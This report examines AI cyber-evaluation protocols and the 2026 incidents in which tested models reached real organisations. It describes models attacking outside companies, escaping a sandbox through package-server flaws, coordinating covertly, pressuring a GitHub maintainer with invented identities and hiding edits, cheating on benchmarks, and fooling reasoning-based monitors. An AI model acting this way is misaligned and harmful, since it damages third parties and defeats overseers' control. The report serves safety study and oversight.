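# Should AI developers' evaluation protocols be standardised and independently audited?

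## How AI developers test models for hacking ability

Before releasing a new model, developers of advanced AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, test how well it can break into computer systems. A model that can find flaws in software helps owners repair them but also helps criminals exploit them, so a developer needs to know how strong this ability is before choosing safeguards. In the summer of 2026, several of these tests reached the systems of real organisations, which raised the question of whether all developers should build and run their tests to a shared standard, and whether independent auditors should check the work.

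Anthropic has tested its models for hacking ability since February 2025, when it ran Claude Sonnet 3.7 on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It has since added harder tests, some of which measure whether a model can find flaws nobody knew about. Models have improved quickly. Before April 2025, no model could complete the expert-level exercises of the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body. About a year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

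Developers use the results to help decide whether to release a model. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) points out that a test which misses a dangerous ability can lead to a risky decision, while one that is too strict can needlessly hold back a useful model. These decisions therefore depend heavily on the evaluation protocol, the full procedure for testing a model: the tasks, environment, access given, monitoring, scoring and reporting.

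### One test from scenario to score

Developers usually test hacking ability with capture-the-flag tasks, which human security experts also use for training. The designers hide a piece of secret data, the "flag", on a simulated system, and the model has to break in and find it.

Developing a test task begins with inventing a scenario. *Addressing Recent Incidents*, by Irregular, a company that builds and runs such tests for AI developers, describes one example. Irregular's engineers wanted to know whether a model could help a malicious employee of a medium-sized company get at sensitive data in its production database, the live database the business runs on. They invented and named the company, and worked out what the attacker would have to do: survey the company's systems, find and use private keys, learn about the target, extract the data and try to avoid detection. Irregular normally checks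 that an invented name does not belong to a real company or website, but in this case it missed a little-known domain.

The engineers then build the testing environment, which consists of the machines, networks, tools and instructions within which a developer tests a model. A small task may need only a container, a walled-off portion of a computer that behaves like a separate machine. Longer attacks need a cyber range, a simulated network for practising or measuring attacks. AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a corporate network and takes 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), an openly available benchmark, contains eight ranges with 156 internal hosts. Even ranges of this size are simpler than real networks. AISI's have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model that takes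 one over may still fail against a well-defended firm.

Most such environments also have to be sandboxes. A sandbox is a testing environment meant to keep what runs inside it from affecting anything outside. Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, use the word more broadly for the whole controlled experiment, including the monitors, the means of stopping a run and the records. The model itself usually runs outside the sandbox. In Inspect, a testing framework that AISI built and other evaluators have adopted, the program running the test receives the model's request to run a command and passes that command into the sandbox. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* distinguishes limits on the tools a model can use, limits that stop it from taking over the computer hosting the sandbox, and limits on what it can reach over the network.

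Network limits depend on egress control, the rules and devices that determine which outside addresses a testing environment can reach. In *Isolation Levels*, the independent evaluation organisation METR describes a simple version in which every sandbox starts with no internet access. Whoever configures the test can then open the sandbox to a few named hosts, such as the registry from which programmers download Python packages, or to the whole internet. OpenAI's containers instead fetched software from an internal service that stood in for the public registries. This reduced direct contact with the internet, but the model could still communicate with the internal service, and in July 2026 it broke through.

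The model next receives a prompt, the written instructions that open the run. Irregular gives the model a goal, details of the environment and directions for using tools such as a shell, the program through which a user types commands to a computer. The prompt is also the obvious place to set the scope, meaning the systems and actions that the test authorises, which can differ widely from those it makes technically possible. OpenAI (2026) describes an AISI test in which the prompt named the simulated networks that the model was allowed to attack and several systems that it had to leave alone. The model also had a live internet connection for downloading tools, but the prompt did not explain how it was allowed to use that connection.

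It helps to distinguish containment failures from out-of-scope actions. In a containment failure, a model reaches systems that its testers believed it could not reach from the test environment. An out-of-scope action is one that the testers did not authorise, whether or not the environment allowed it. If testers deliberately give a model internet access and it uses that access to attack a stranger's website, the model has acted out of scope even though the containment worked as designed.

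Once the run starts, the model works alone. It reasons, issues a command, reads the output and reasons again. A model that uses tools in this way is called an "agent". Irregular's more elaborate simulations run to hundreds of turns. In the runs that Anthropic examined after its 2026 incidents, the model worked for between roughly 10 and 34 hours, and one run contained 1,881 actions. A budget limits each attempt. Irregular caps the number of interactions, while AISI caps the number of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and allowed up to 100 million of them for an attempt on a range. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) counted an attempt as a failure once the model had cost more than $3 to run.

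While the model works, software records its reasoning, commands and results, and ideally the network traffic too. Part of the scoring is mechanical. Irregular's flag is a string that nobody could guess, and the run succeeds if the string appears anywhere in a command, its output or the model's own text. On a range, evaluators can also count the steps completed. Claude Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps. AISI tried a newer version of the same model, which finished in 6 of 10 attempts.

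A model that captures the flag may not have the skill being tested, because it may have broken the rules to get there. All five models in one AISI study tried shortcuts or prohibited actions, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. A person or another model therefore has to read the transcripts. Researchers at NIST, the US government's standards and measurement agency, used AI reviewers to flag possible cheating and then checked the flagged cases by hand. They found it useful to start with reviewers that flagged too much, since a false alarm does less harm than a missed case.

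### Why developers take the safeguards off

A model on general release usually comes with classifiers, which are separate programs that read its inputs and outputs and block harmful requests such as writing malware, and with monitoring for signs of misuse. Developers commonly remove these protections for hacking tests, because otherwise the results would reflect the protections rather than the model's own ability.

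Anthropic's June 2026 system card (its report of test results for a release) shows how much safeguards can affect scores. Mythos 5, which runs without the classifiers that detect hacking work, scored far higher than Claude Opus 4.8 on tests of skills such as exploit development. Fable 5 has those classifiers, which redirect hacking work to Opus 4.8, so it performed much like Opus 4.8. Anyone who tested only Fable 5 would have learned little about what Mythos 5 could do. Results without the classifiers matter even if most customers never use a model without them, because thieves may steal a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) and some partners receive access with reduced safeguards.

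Ordinary monitoring is also poorly suited to hacking tests, which consist entirely of suspicious activity. Irregular reports that existing tools flag most of what the model is supposed to be doing. A useful monitor would have to be configured with the exercise's scope and react only when the model leaves it. Neither AISI nor Anthropic had such a monitor on the tests that went wrong in 2026.

Once classifiers and monitoring are removed, the environment becomes the main barrier between the model and everyone else. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Safety training, which is meant to make a model behave acceptably without any filter, usually remains as another layer, as it did in Anthropic's incidents. But a capture-the-flag prompt tells the model to attack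 something, so safety training can at best make it notice that it has the wrong target, which is much harder than refusing to attack at all. Testers also sometimes give the model internet access, because real attackers use the internet and a test without it may understate the danger.

### Who builds and runs the tests

The developer owns the model, decides which version to test and with which safeguards, and uses the results. It runs many tests itself. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported five capability evaluations alongside cyber-range tests by AISI.

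Third-party evaluators, organisations other than the developer that build or run tests of its models, do much of the remaining work. Anthropic says it uses them because they offer more varied scenarios than it could build alone and provide an independent assessment. Both Anthropic and OpenAI use tests from one such evaluator, Irregular, according to Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations*. Before a release, Irregular usually has about 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations or more on the new model, an existing one for comparison and often others. Even a thousand runs of 200 turns each would produce 200,000 actions, more than any team of people could read in three days. The events that matter are also rare. Irregular estimates that its incidents occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations.

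Government institutes are third-party evaluators with a public mandate. Britain has AISI, and the United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST. Anthropic lists both institutes and METR among its outside testers. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that developers trust the institute enough to let it switch off their classifiers. AISI argues that state evaluators can also draw on national-security expertise that others lack. AISI also supplies sandboxing tools, which CAISI, METR and the evaluator Apollo Research have all used.

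With this division of labour, one organisation may write the prompt while another builds the network. The test as a whole can be wrong even if each does its part as it understands the job. In the tests behind Anthropic's incidents, according to the prompt there was no internet access, but the machines in Irregular's environment had it, and neither company knew.

### What a standard could cover, and what an audit adds

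Calls to "standardise evaluations" can refer to the test environment, the measurement and reporting of ability, or the handling of incidents. Rules for the environment would cover which outside addresses it can reach, which passwords and keys the model could obtain, and who confirms before the run that the sandbox is closed. Reports of ability would need to state the token budget, because AISI found that Mythos Preview kept making progress up to the limit of 100 million tokens. They would also need to identify the exact version of the model, as the jump from 3 to 6 successes on The Last Ones shows. Rules for incidents would cover who may stop a run, who tells an organisation that a model has attacked it, and what evidence the parties keep and share.

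Developers can improve the test environment, the scoring or the handling of incidents without improving the other two. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026) proposes a short protocol that outsiders could inspect. Testers would state the objective and scope; list the tools, credentials and routes out of the environment; try those routes before the run; preserve transcripts and network records; and decide in advance who pauses a test, who escalates a problem and who notifies the people affected. The protocol covers the environment and incident handling well but has almost nothing on scoring, so a developer could follow it fully and still publish a result that nobody could compare with a rival's. A developer could equally produce careful, comparable scores in a poorly contained environment.

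A standard is a written set of requirements that someone can use to check a testing environment or procedure. In an audit, an independent party inspects evidence to determine whether stated requirements are met or claims are true in practice. Accreditation is formal recognition that an evaluator or auditor is competent to do a defined kind of work.

Restaurant inspections illustrate the difference between a standard, an audit and accreditation. The rule that chilled food must stay below a certain temperature is a standard. An audit happens when an outside inspector measures the temperature in the fridge and reads last month's temperature log. Accreditation means that another body has established that the inspector knows how to inspect kitchens. A restaurant can obey the rule for years without anyone auditing it, and even an accredited inspector can't assess the fridge without access to the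 kitchen.

Hacking tests already have something like a standardised protocol. In August 2026 Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a list of practices, including using a sandbox with no internet access by default and checking that configuration before each evaluation. Each commitment is a promise from the testing organisation to Anthropic, so an independent audit would require both to let an outsider see the configuration and the logs.

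## How tests reached real systems in 2026

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched its records and found that its models had entered outside systems too. By August 7, AISI, Meta and the security start-up Frontier Security had reported cases of their own.

Almost everything the public knows about these events comes from the organisations that built, commissioned or ran the tests. METR has examined the Hugging Face case from inside OpenAI and has an agreement to investigate Anthropic's incidents, but most of the figures have no second source, and Anthropic has already had to correct some of its own figures. The cases also differ in what went wrong. Some testers unknowingly left an internet connection open, OpenAI's models broke through a barrier, and AISI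 opened the connection on purpose.

### Internet access left open by mistake

Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all used test environments from Irregular, and that models from all three companies got onto the internet and compromised outside organisations.

On July 23, Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 runs in which a model could have obtained internet access. It found the first suspicious transcripts that day and stopped all its hacking evaluations. By the next day it had identified three incidents, involving six runs. It contacted Irregular and the three affected organisations on July 27 and published its findings on July 30. The two organisations it had managed to reach by then had not noticed anything. The earliest attack dated from April, so the evidence had been in Anthropic's transcripts for about three months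 before the review found it within a day.

Claude Opus 4.7 did the most damage. Its exercise used the fictional company whose name matched a real website without Irregular's knowledge. In four runs, the model got stuck on the simulated target, found the real company online and attacked that instead. It extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In the run Anthropic later studied most closely, the model also downloaded users' email addresses, read chat histories and deleted a user account, and it stopped only when the company's system no longer responded.

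In a different exercise, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package in the hour or so before PyPI's security systems removed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that collect new packages to inspect them. One system leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter that company's database. The model had not picked this company as a target and had no information about it when publishing the package.

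The remaining July case involved an unreleased research model. Its simulated target shut down on schedule after 24 hours, in the middle of the exercise. The model searched for it, scanned about 9,000 other targets on the internet, broke into one company's application and downloaded files.

The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised in its written reasoning that it had reached a real company but carried on, in two of the four runs because it concluded that the company must be part of the exercise. Mythos 5 wrote early in its run that publishing the package would not be acceptable on the real internet, then concluded that the internet was a simulation and did not revise that conclusion. The research model eventually recognised a real company's name, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

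In July, Anthropic tentatively suggested that more advanced models might respond better, because the research model was the newest of the three. But when Anthropic later restarted it from the point where it had backed off, the model backed off again within ten actions in only 5.5% of attempts, so the original good behaviour may well have been luck. A simulated exercise with a similar misconfiguration gives better evidence of improvement. In it, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the more recent Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time.

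Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, meaning their disposition to behave as their developers intend. The models had, after all, read in their prompts that they had no internet access. On September 9 it withdrew that description and said it should not have relied so heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It now thinks the models interpreted the evidence in a biased way to justify carrying on, and that they pursued their task recklessly.

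Anthropic's experiments with Mythos 5 are fairly good evidence of bias. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence from the run in isolation, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly labelled only about 1% that way. Anthropic also replayed the moment when the model committed to publishing the package, adding stronger signs that the internet was real. The model then acknowledged that possibility 88% of the time, up from about 11%, but it went ahead about as often as before.

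Plain instructions stopped the model more often than hints did. When Opus 4.7 was replayed from the moment it found the real company, it acted against the company's site in about 69% of attempts, and a record showing that the business had existed for years made almost no difference. A notice on the site forbidding access cut the rate to about 23%, and a note from the operator cut it to zero. The original prompts contained nothing like that note. Irregular says its instructions gave the internal addresses where the model would find its target, while Anthropic says no prompt stated which systems were in scope. Both can be true, since giving a model its target's address doesn't specify which other systems are off limits.

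The effect of an instruction also faded quickly. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 of its scope immediately before a harmful step, the model stopped 90% of the time, but it stopped only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. An instruction at the top of the prompt might therefore have little effect by the thousandth action. However, Anthropic inserted its reminders late in a run that had already gone wrong, which is a harder case than a clear rule from the outset.

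#### A fourth incident, found in August

Anthropic's July search had missed some transcripts. In August, while assembling material for METR, staff found more runs with internet access, including an incident from January 2026 involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model had accidentally made its own target unreachable, so the exercise could not be solved. It tried to abandon the task eight times, but a fault in Anthropic's testing software prevented it. It then gained administrator access to an outside organisation's system, changed the system's settings and read one person's personal information. The run ended when the model used up its token budget. Anthropic rated this incident as less worrying than the others, largely because the model had tried to give up.

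The total is therefore seven runs in four incidents. The oldest incident went unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. A first pass picked out 9.2 million for closer review by a Claude model. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. Anthropic says it has notified everyone affected.

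The wider search makes the new total more credible than the old one, but Anthropic found a weakness in automated review during the same investigation. It tested whether an existing monitor, which reads a model's reasoning along with its actions, would have caught the incidents. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's repeated statements that everything was simulated led the monitor to treat the actions as simulated too. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of them. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught the behaviour reliably, and the classifiers that ship with Fable 5 would have stopped all three of the July incidents.

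#### OpenAI's and Meta's models in Irregular's tests

On July 29, Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had also reached the internet from one of Irregular's environments, and OpenAI made this public on August 4. Again the fictional target shared its name with a real domain. A model exploited a basic weakness in the real website, then found and used credentials for operating it. When OpenAI published, Irregular had found no effect beyond the site's own data, but its audit was still under way. Irregular had paused the evaluations, and the affected parties knew about the incident.

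Meta confirmed a similar incident on August 5. Its spokesperson said a misconfiguration by Irregular had "inadvertently allowed one of our models access to the internet" (news report quoted by the programmer Willison, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, 2026). Meta also said the model had exploited a security vulnerability in a third-party service (Reuters, *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing*, 2026).

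Other details come from unnamed sources cited by The Information, a technology news site. Its reporter Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and wrote that it had changed the victim's internal systems. Meta's disclosure had not specified the model, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta’s Muse Spark 1.1 hacked an external organization during cybersecurity test*. The identification is now fairly safe, since the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) treated it as established in a letter to Meta's chief executive. The claim that the model changed internal systems is weaker, because Mann attributes it to a single person. Public accounts have not named the victim, so outsiders cannot check how much harm the model did.

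Irregular says that all the disclosures after July 30 concern the same underlying issue, which began with one evaluation scenario, and that different developers' models attacked the same little-known domain. If so, counting each company's announcement as a separate victim probably counts the same website more than once. Irregular's explanation does not cover everything. Anthropic says that each of its three July incidents arose in a different scenario, and that only the Opus 4.7 attacks involved that domain name. All three involved an open internet connection. Irregular also says that one model went to another site with a similar name and picked up credentials that someone had posted publicly.

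Irregular disabled the affected evaluation and reviewed its logs. It also cut off internet access for all the models it tests until it has a new process for containing them, Semafor reported, citing a person familiar with the matter. Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models for several weeks and internal ones for a shorter time. Both had resumed by August 31, with extra checks. Anthropic also paused its riskier environments for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks. Some of these environments remained closed at the end of August. During the pause, Anthropic searched transcripts from its recent internal evaluations and found more misconfigured sandboxes that models had made use of, but no case in which this had compromised an outside system.

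### A barrier that the models broke

OpenAI's models got out by exploiting flaws in Artifactory, the internal service that supplied their software packages, not through a connection OpenAI had accidentally left open. JFrog, which makes Artifactory, did not know about the flaws.

The trouble started in training, two months before the attack on Hugging Face. In May, according to OpenAI, models that were supposed to be working separately began leaving each other notes in Artifactory, at first to request missing files. By May 26, some had used Artifactory to reach the internet. An OpenAI team noticed both the notes and the forbidden internet access around that time, but the leaders who later handled the security response did not understand their significance.

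On June 26, models taking a test called ExploitGym gained administrator rights over Artifactory. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and investigators traced the activity to the test, but the on-call staff advised that it did not need to be stopped. The models overloaded Artifactory, which failed on July 4. Responders investigating the failure on July 5 found clear signs of a break-in, took Artifactory offline and revoked the models' credentials. OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog on July 6 and restarted its hacking tests on July 7. On July 8, the models regained internet access through a different flaw.

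The agents went to Hugging Face because they inferred it might hold answers to ExploitGym. Between July 11 and July 13 they ran code on 41 of the systems that serve Hugging Face's datasets, took full control of at least one machine, obtained passwords and keys for several internal services, read a limited amount of internal data and copied four private code repositories. They coordinated the attack over several days on a shared, unauthorised message board, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

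Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself. In a notice on July 16, Willison records, it attributed the attack to an AI agent but did not know which model was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the breach had affected its data. On July 19, an alert about unusual activity on OpenAI's research network set off an investigation, and on July 20 OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its models had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, which helped the companies connect their investigations. By then the models had been online for twelve days.

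The same episode also affected organisations other than Hugging Face. The models used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four other services, using one as a relay and another for storage. They also took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing company, although Modal says its own platform remained secure. On July 19 they gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products.

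OpenAI's findings of August 26 help explain why the models went so far. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that these 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board during the attack. Most of the models had already cheated to get the secret data they needed. But they had read the public description of ExploitGym and concluded that the scoring would also check how they had found the answer. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores. Some models refused to take part, and a few tried to stop others from moving private data.

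OpenAI says the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. At the time, it had this kind of monitoring on many training runs but not on these tests. The estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI improved its monitoring methods with the incident in mind. More monitoring might not have been enough. People investigated ordinary alerts on June 27 and July 5. The first time, they let the test continue, and the second time, they repaired the fault they had found and restarted within two days.

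OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym runs on July 19 and 20 and then blocked the test from running. It notified Hugging Face on July 20 and the public a day later. OpenAI first described the more capable of the two models involved as a pre-release model, then clarified a week later that it was a research prototype that the company had never intended to release and had deactivated. The other model was GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without safeguards that the released version has. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold on August 26.

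### Internet access allowed without clear limits

AISI deliberately gave its models internet access while comparing a new cyber range with an existing one. It ran seven models on the ranges, 122 times in total. In 10 of those runs, AISI found 19 actions that it had not authorised against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in the same run.

The most serious incident took place on GitHub, where programmers publish and review code. Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used invented identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the model edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. It also sent messages and files to real people and left public notes offering to cooperate with other agents on the same exercise. Some of those agents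 later found and used the notes. AISI said it had never before seen a model try to manipulate real people in this way.

GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions were more modest. According to OpenAI, the model used a GitHub credential that another developer's agent had left in public and opened accounts with outside services, and it briefly exposed a server containing attack code to the internet. The server did not work as intended, and there is no sign that anyone else's system contacted it.

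Nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs went out of scope, or about one in five, compared with one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35. The runs were not independent of one another, so this gap may overstate the difference between the models. Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent, and later agents picked up what earlier ones had left behind. AISI warns against using so few events to estimate how often such behaviour would occur elsewhere.

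The sandbox held throughout, and no model tried to break into AISI's other systems. The weak point was the authorisation, because the prompt gave no rules for using the internet. AISI had assumed that models with safety training would not need any. In some runs, a mistake in the task description also led the model to conclude, wrongly, that it could not succeed within the rules. That mistake can't fully explain the behaviour, because in other runs the model had everything it needed for the intended solution and still went outside the scope.

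AISI noticed the activity faster than the testers in the other cases that affected outsiders. The unauthorised actions began on July 25. On the morning of July 28, its general security monitoring picked up unusual data leaving a test machine, and within about an hour staff ended all the runs and isolated the machines. AISI also switched off internal access to its most capable models. It worked with GitHub to remove what the agents left behind and notify the users they had approached. It informed OpenAI on August 3 and published its report the next day. Its investigation found no resulting harm, but AISI acknowledges that in several cases alert people, rather than any technical barrier, prevented it.

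### Network rules that left the answers within reach

A smaller case involved Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI that anyone can download and run. Frontier Security was testing the model's hacking ability in a sandbox that the firm expected to block outside access. The network rules let the model reach GitHub, where it downloaded the official files of the benchmark it was taking and searched them for solutions, according to eSecurity Planet's *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap*. Kimi K3 did not break into anything, because the files were public, but its search undermined the test result.

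The reports, from early August, differ on who was at fault. Frontier Security's chief executive, Yaron Singer, accepted that there was "a leak in the sandbox" but thought the model's willingness to use it pointed to weaker internal guardrails. *Kimi K3 Escaped Its Sandbox and Cheated the Benchmark* (Callahan, 2026) recounts that AISI blamed the tester's configuration. AISI has the stronger case. Kimi K3 may well have weak guardrails, but looking up answers is poor evidence of that, since OpenAI's models had broken into another company for the same purpose a month earlier.

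Frontier Security mainly proposes changes to the test environment. It recommends that testers block network access by default, allow only the connections a task needs, and check what the model actually did, according to The Next Web (2026).

### The incidents side by side

| Incident | Evaluator | Failed barrier | Means of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and a research model enter three organisations' systems (from April) | Anthropic, in environments built by Irregular | Internet access left open by mistake | Anthropic's review of old transcripts, July 23–24 |
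| Early Opus 4.6 enters an outside system (January) | Anthropic, in an environment built by Irregular | Internet access left open by mistake | Anthropic, while collecting transcripts for METR in August |
| OpenAI model attacks a real website | Irregular | Internet access left open by mistake | Irregular, which told OpenAI on July 29 |
| Meta model, reportedly Muse Spark 1.1, attacks another company | Irregular, for Meta | Internet access left open by mistake | Not part of Meta's public statement of August 5 |
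| OpenAI models break into Hugging Face (July 11–13) | OpenAI | Unknown flaws in the internal package service | Hugging Face's own security team; separately, an OpenAI alert on July 19 |
| Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol act against real people and services (July 25–28) | AISI | No clear rules for the internet access that AISI allowed | AISI's general security monitoring, July 28 |
| Kimi K3 reads benchmark answers | Frontier Security | Network rules that left GitHub reachable | Frontier Security's researchers |

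## Whether the failures are systematic or one-off errors

The incidents of 2026 may have been a few separate mistakes that the testers have since corrected. Or they may have come from habits that developers and evaluators share, in which case more will follow until those habits change. The case for a common standard depends heavily on which is true, because a company can correct its own mistake without a standard.

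Safety engineers call a failure systematic when it has a definite cause in a design or procedure and will recur under the same conditions until someone changes that cause. By this definition, an internet connection wrongly left open in a test environment is always systematic, because every run in that environment has it. The dispute is about whether the cause is limited to one exercise, limited to one evaluator, or present in the way the whole industry tests models for hacking ability.

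### The argument for isolated mistakes

Irregular makes the most direct case that the failures were a one-off error. It traces all the disclosures about its environments to one scenario and says it had fixed the problem before the first disclosure. Martin (2026) reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that a spokesperson called the Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta cases "the exact same evaluation-environment issue".

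Anthropic's July incidents arose in three scenarios. They fit this account only if Irregular is referring to the fictional company name that matched a real domain. Only one exercise used that name, while at least three had the open connection. The connection mattered more, because the clash of names would have been harmless without it.

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure, which also seemed to favour a one-off error. It has withdrawn that description but still believes the incidents would not have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended. A containment mistake therefore remains a necessary part of the explanation, but it need not be a one-off, because an organisation can repeat an operational mistake for years. The withdrawal strengthens the case that the failures are systematic, because a model's recklessness persists across environments,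 while a misconfiguration is limited to one evaluator. Mythos 5 acted against outsiders in tests by both Irregular and AISI, and GPT-5.6 Sol was involved both at AISI and in the attack on Hugging Face.

Shortly after Anthropic's disclosure, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler wrote that two disclosures in nine days "do not establish an industry pattern", although they showed that the risk was no longer hypothetical. That was a fair judgement on two reports, one of which had prompted the other, but it came before the August disclosures, which added a government institute, another developer and another evaluator.

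Those later cases better support the view that the failures were isolated mistakes, because the testers went wrong in such different ways. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* warns against treating them as four instances of the same escape. It cites a later alert in which Lowenstein Sandler distinguished three kinds of failure at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI, and cautioned that anyone who confused them might choose the wrong remedy. An unknown flaw in a package server shares no technical cause with a forgotten internet connection or a prompt that lacks rules. A tester who had prevented any one of these would still have been exposed to the other two.

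### Signs of a shared weakness

The testers made different technical mistakes, but Anthropic, OpenAI and AISI all lacked suitable monitoring for the tests that went wrong. Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but acknowledges that it mostly ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

Anthropic's case is hard to explain by general carelessness about security. In April 2026 it began a company-wide effort to strengthen its security, which took priority over other work, including research, where necessary. It moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. By its own account, the effort missed evaluations, especially third-party ones. Anthropic had recognised outbound connections as a danger but did not check for them in the evaluations where it was instructing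 models to hack.

Inexperience is an even less likely explanation for AISI's failure, since other evaluators use its sandboxing tools. AISI says that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. It also says that testing with internet access on and the developers' filters off has been common practice in the field. AISI has an obvious interest in presenting its choice as normal, but if this is accurate, other evaluators were running the same risk, and some may have avoided an incident only because their models were weaker or their exercises easier. However, AISI says it already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations, which suggests that its gap was confined to this kind of test.

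The failures could plausibly be systematic because models are improving. A test environment that was adequate for the models of 2025 could become inadequate at every evaluator within the same few months, even if the evaluators worked independently. OpenAI takes this view of the incidents at AISI and Irregular, which it groups with the Hugging Face attack as parts of one broader challenge, in which the security around models has to advance along with their abilities. Improved ability explains the Hugging Face attack well, because finding an unknown flaw takes considerable skill. It explains the Irregular cases less well, because they depended more on an open connection than on new skill. The website that several models attacked lacked common protections, and Irregular says most leading models would have found it easy to exploit.

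The disclosures came close together because each search prompted another, but the incidents went back to January. Lowenstein Sandler observed that the parties that caused the incidents held the main evidence and examined it only when something else drew their attention to it. An evaluator that has reported no incidents may therefore have had none or may not have looked for them.

The known cases are therefore a minimum. When Martin asked Irregular whether any of its other clients had experienced the problem, the company said its investigation was continuing and declined to give further details. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* mentions that researchers have accused OpenAI's agents of using at least ten sites that OpenAI had not disclosed. Neither report establishes that there were more victims, but given both, it is unsafe to treat the published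 list as complete. An argument that the failures were isolated needs a nearly complete list.

Public bodies have largely acted as though the failures are systematic. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), published in October, gives the whole industry ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise their operators' controls. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), also published that month, describes AISI's own incident as one of several across the sector, while noting that the circumstances differed. These responses are judgements about what to do under uncertainty and don't add to the evidence on how often testing environments fail.

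### What the failure rates measure

Anthropic's first review found six affected runs among 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. This looks reassuringly low, but evaluators run tests in very large numbers. Let p be the chance that a single run causes an incident, and n the number of runs. If the runs are independent, the chance that all n pass without incident is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one incident is

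1 − (1 − p)^n

If the chance of an incident is 1 in 23,500 per run, the chance of at least one incident is about 4% in 1,000 runs, 35% in 10,000 and 99% in 100,000. An organisation that tested on the scale of Anthropic's review would almost certainly have an incident. The calculation excludes the seventh run, which Anthropic found in August, because it came from transcripts outside the original 141,006.

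The formula assumes independent runs, but these were far from independent. Four of the six runs came from the scenario with the clashing name, a trap present in every run of that scenario and almost no others. Counting incidents instead of runs gives three in 141,006, or 1 in 47,000, and lowers the chance of an incident in 10,000 runs from 35% to about 19%. This estimate is still very uncertain. Even if the three incidents were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate would be roughly 1 in 230,000 to 1 in 16,000. They were not fully independent, because all three depended on open connections in one evaluator's environments.

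An average incident rate can conceal large differences between scenarios. As a hypothetical example, if Anthropic had run the scenario with the clashing name 100 times, its incident rate would be 4 in 100, against 2 in 140,906 for everything else. Another 100 runs of the faulty scenario would have about a 98% chance of producing at least one incident, compared with about 13% for 10,000 runs of the other scenarios. Finding the faulty scenario would therefore help an evaluator plan its next round of tests far more than knowing the overall average.

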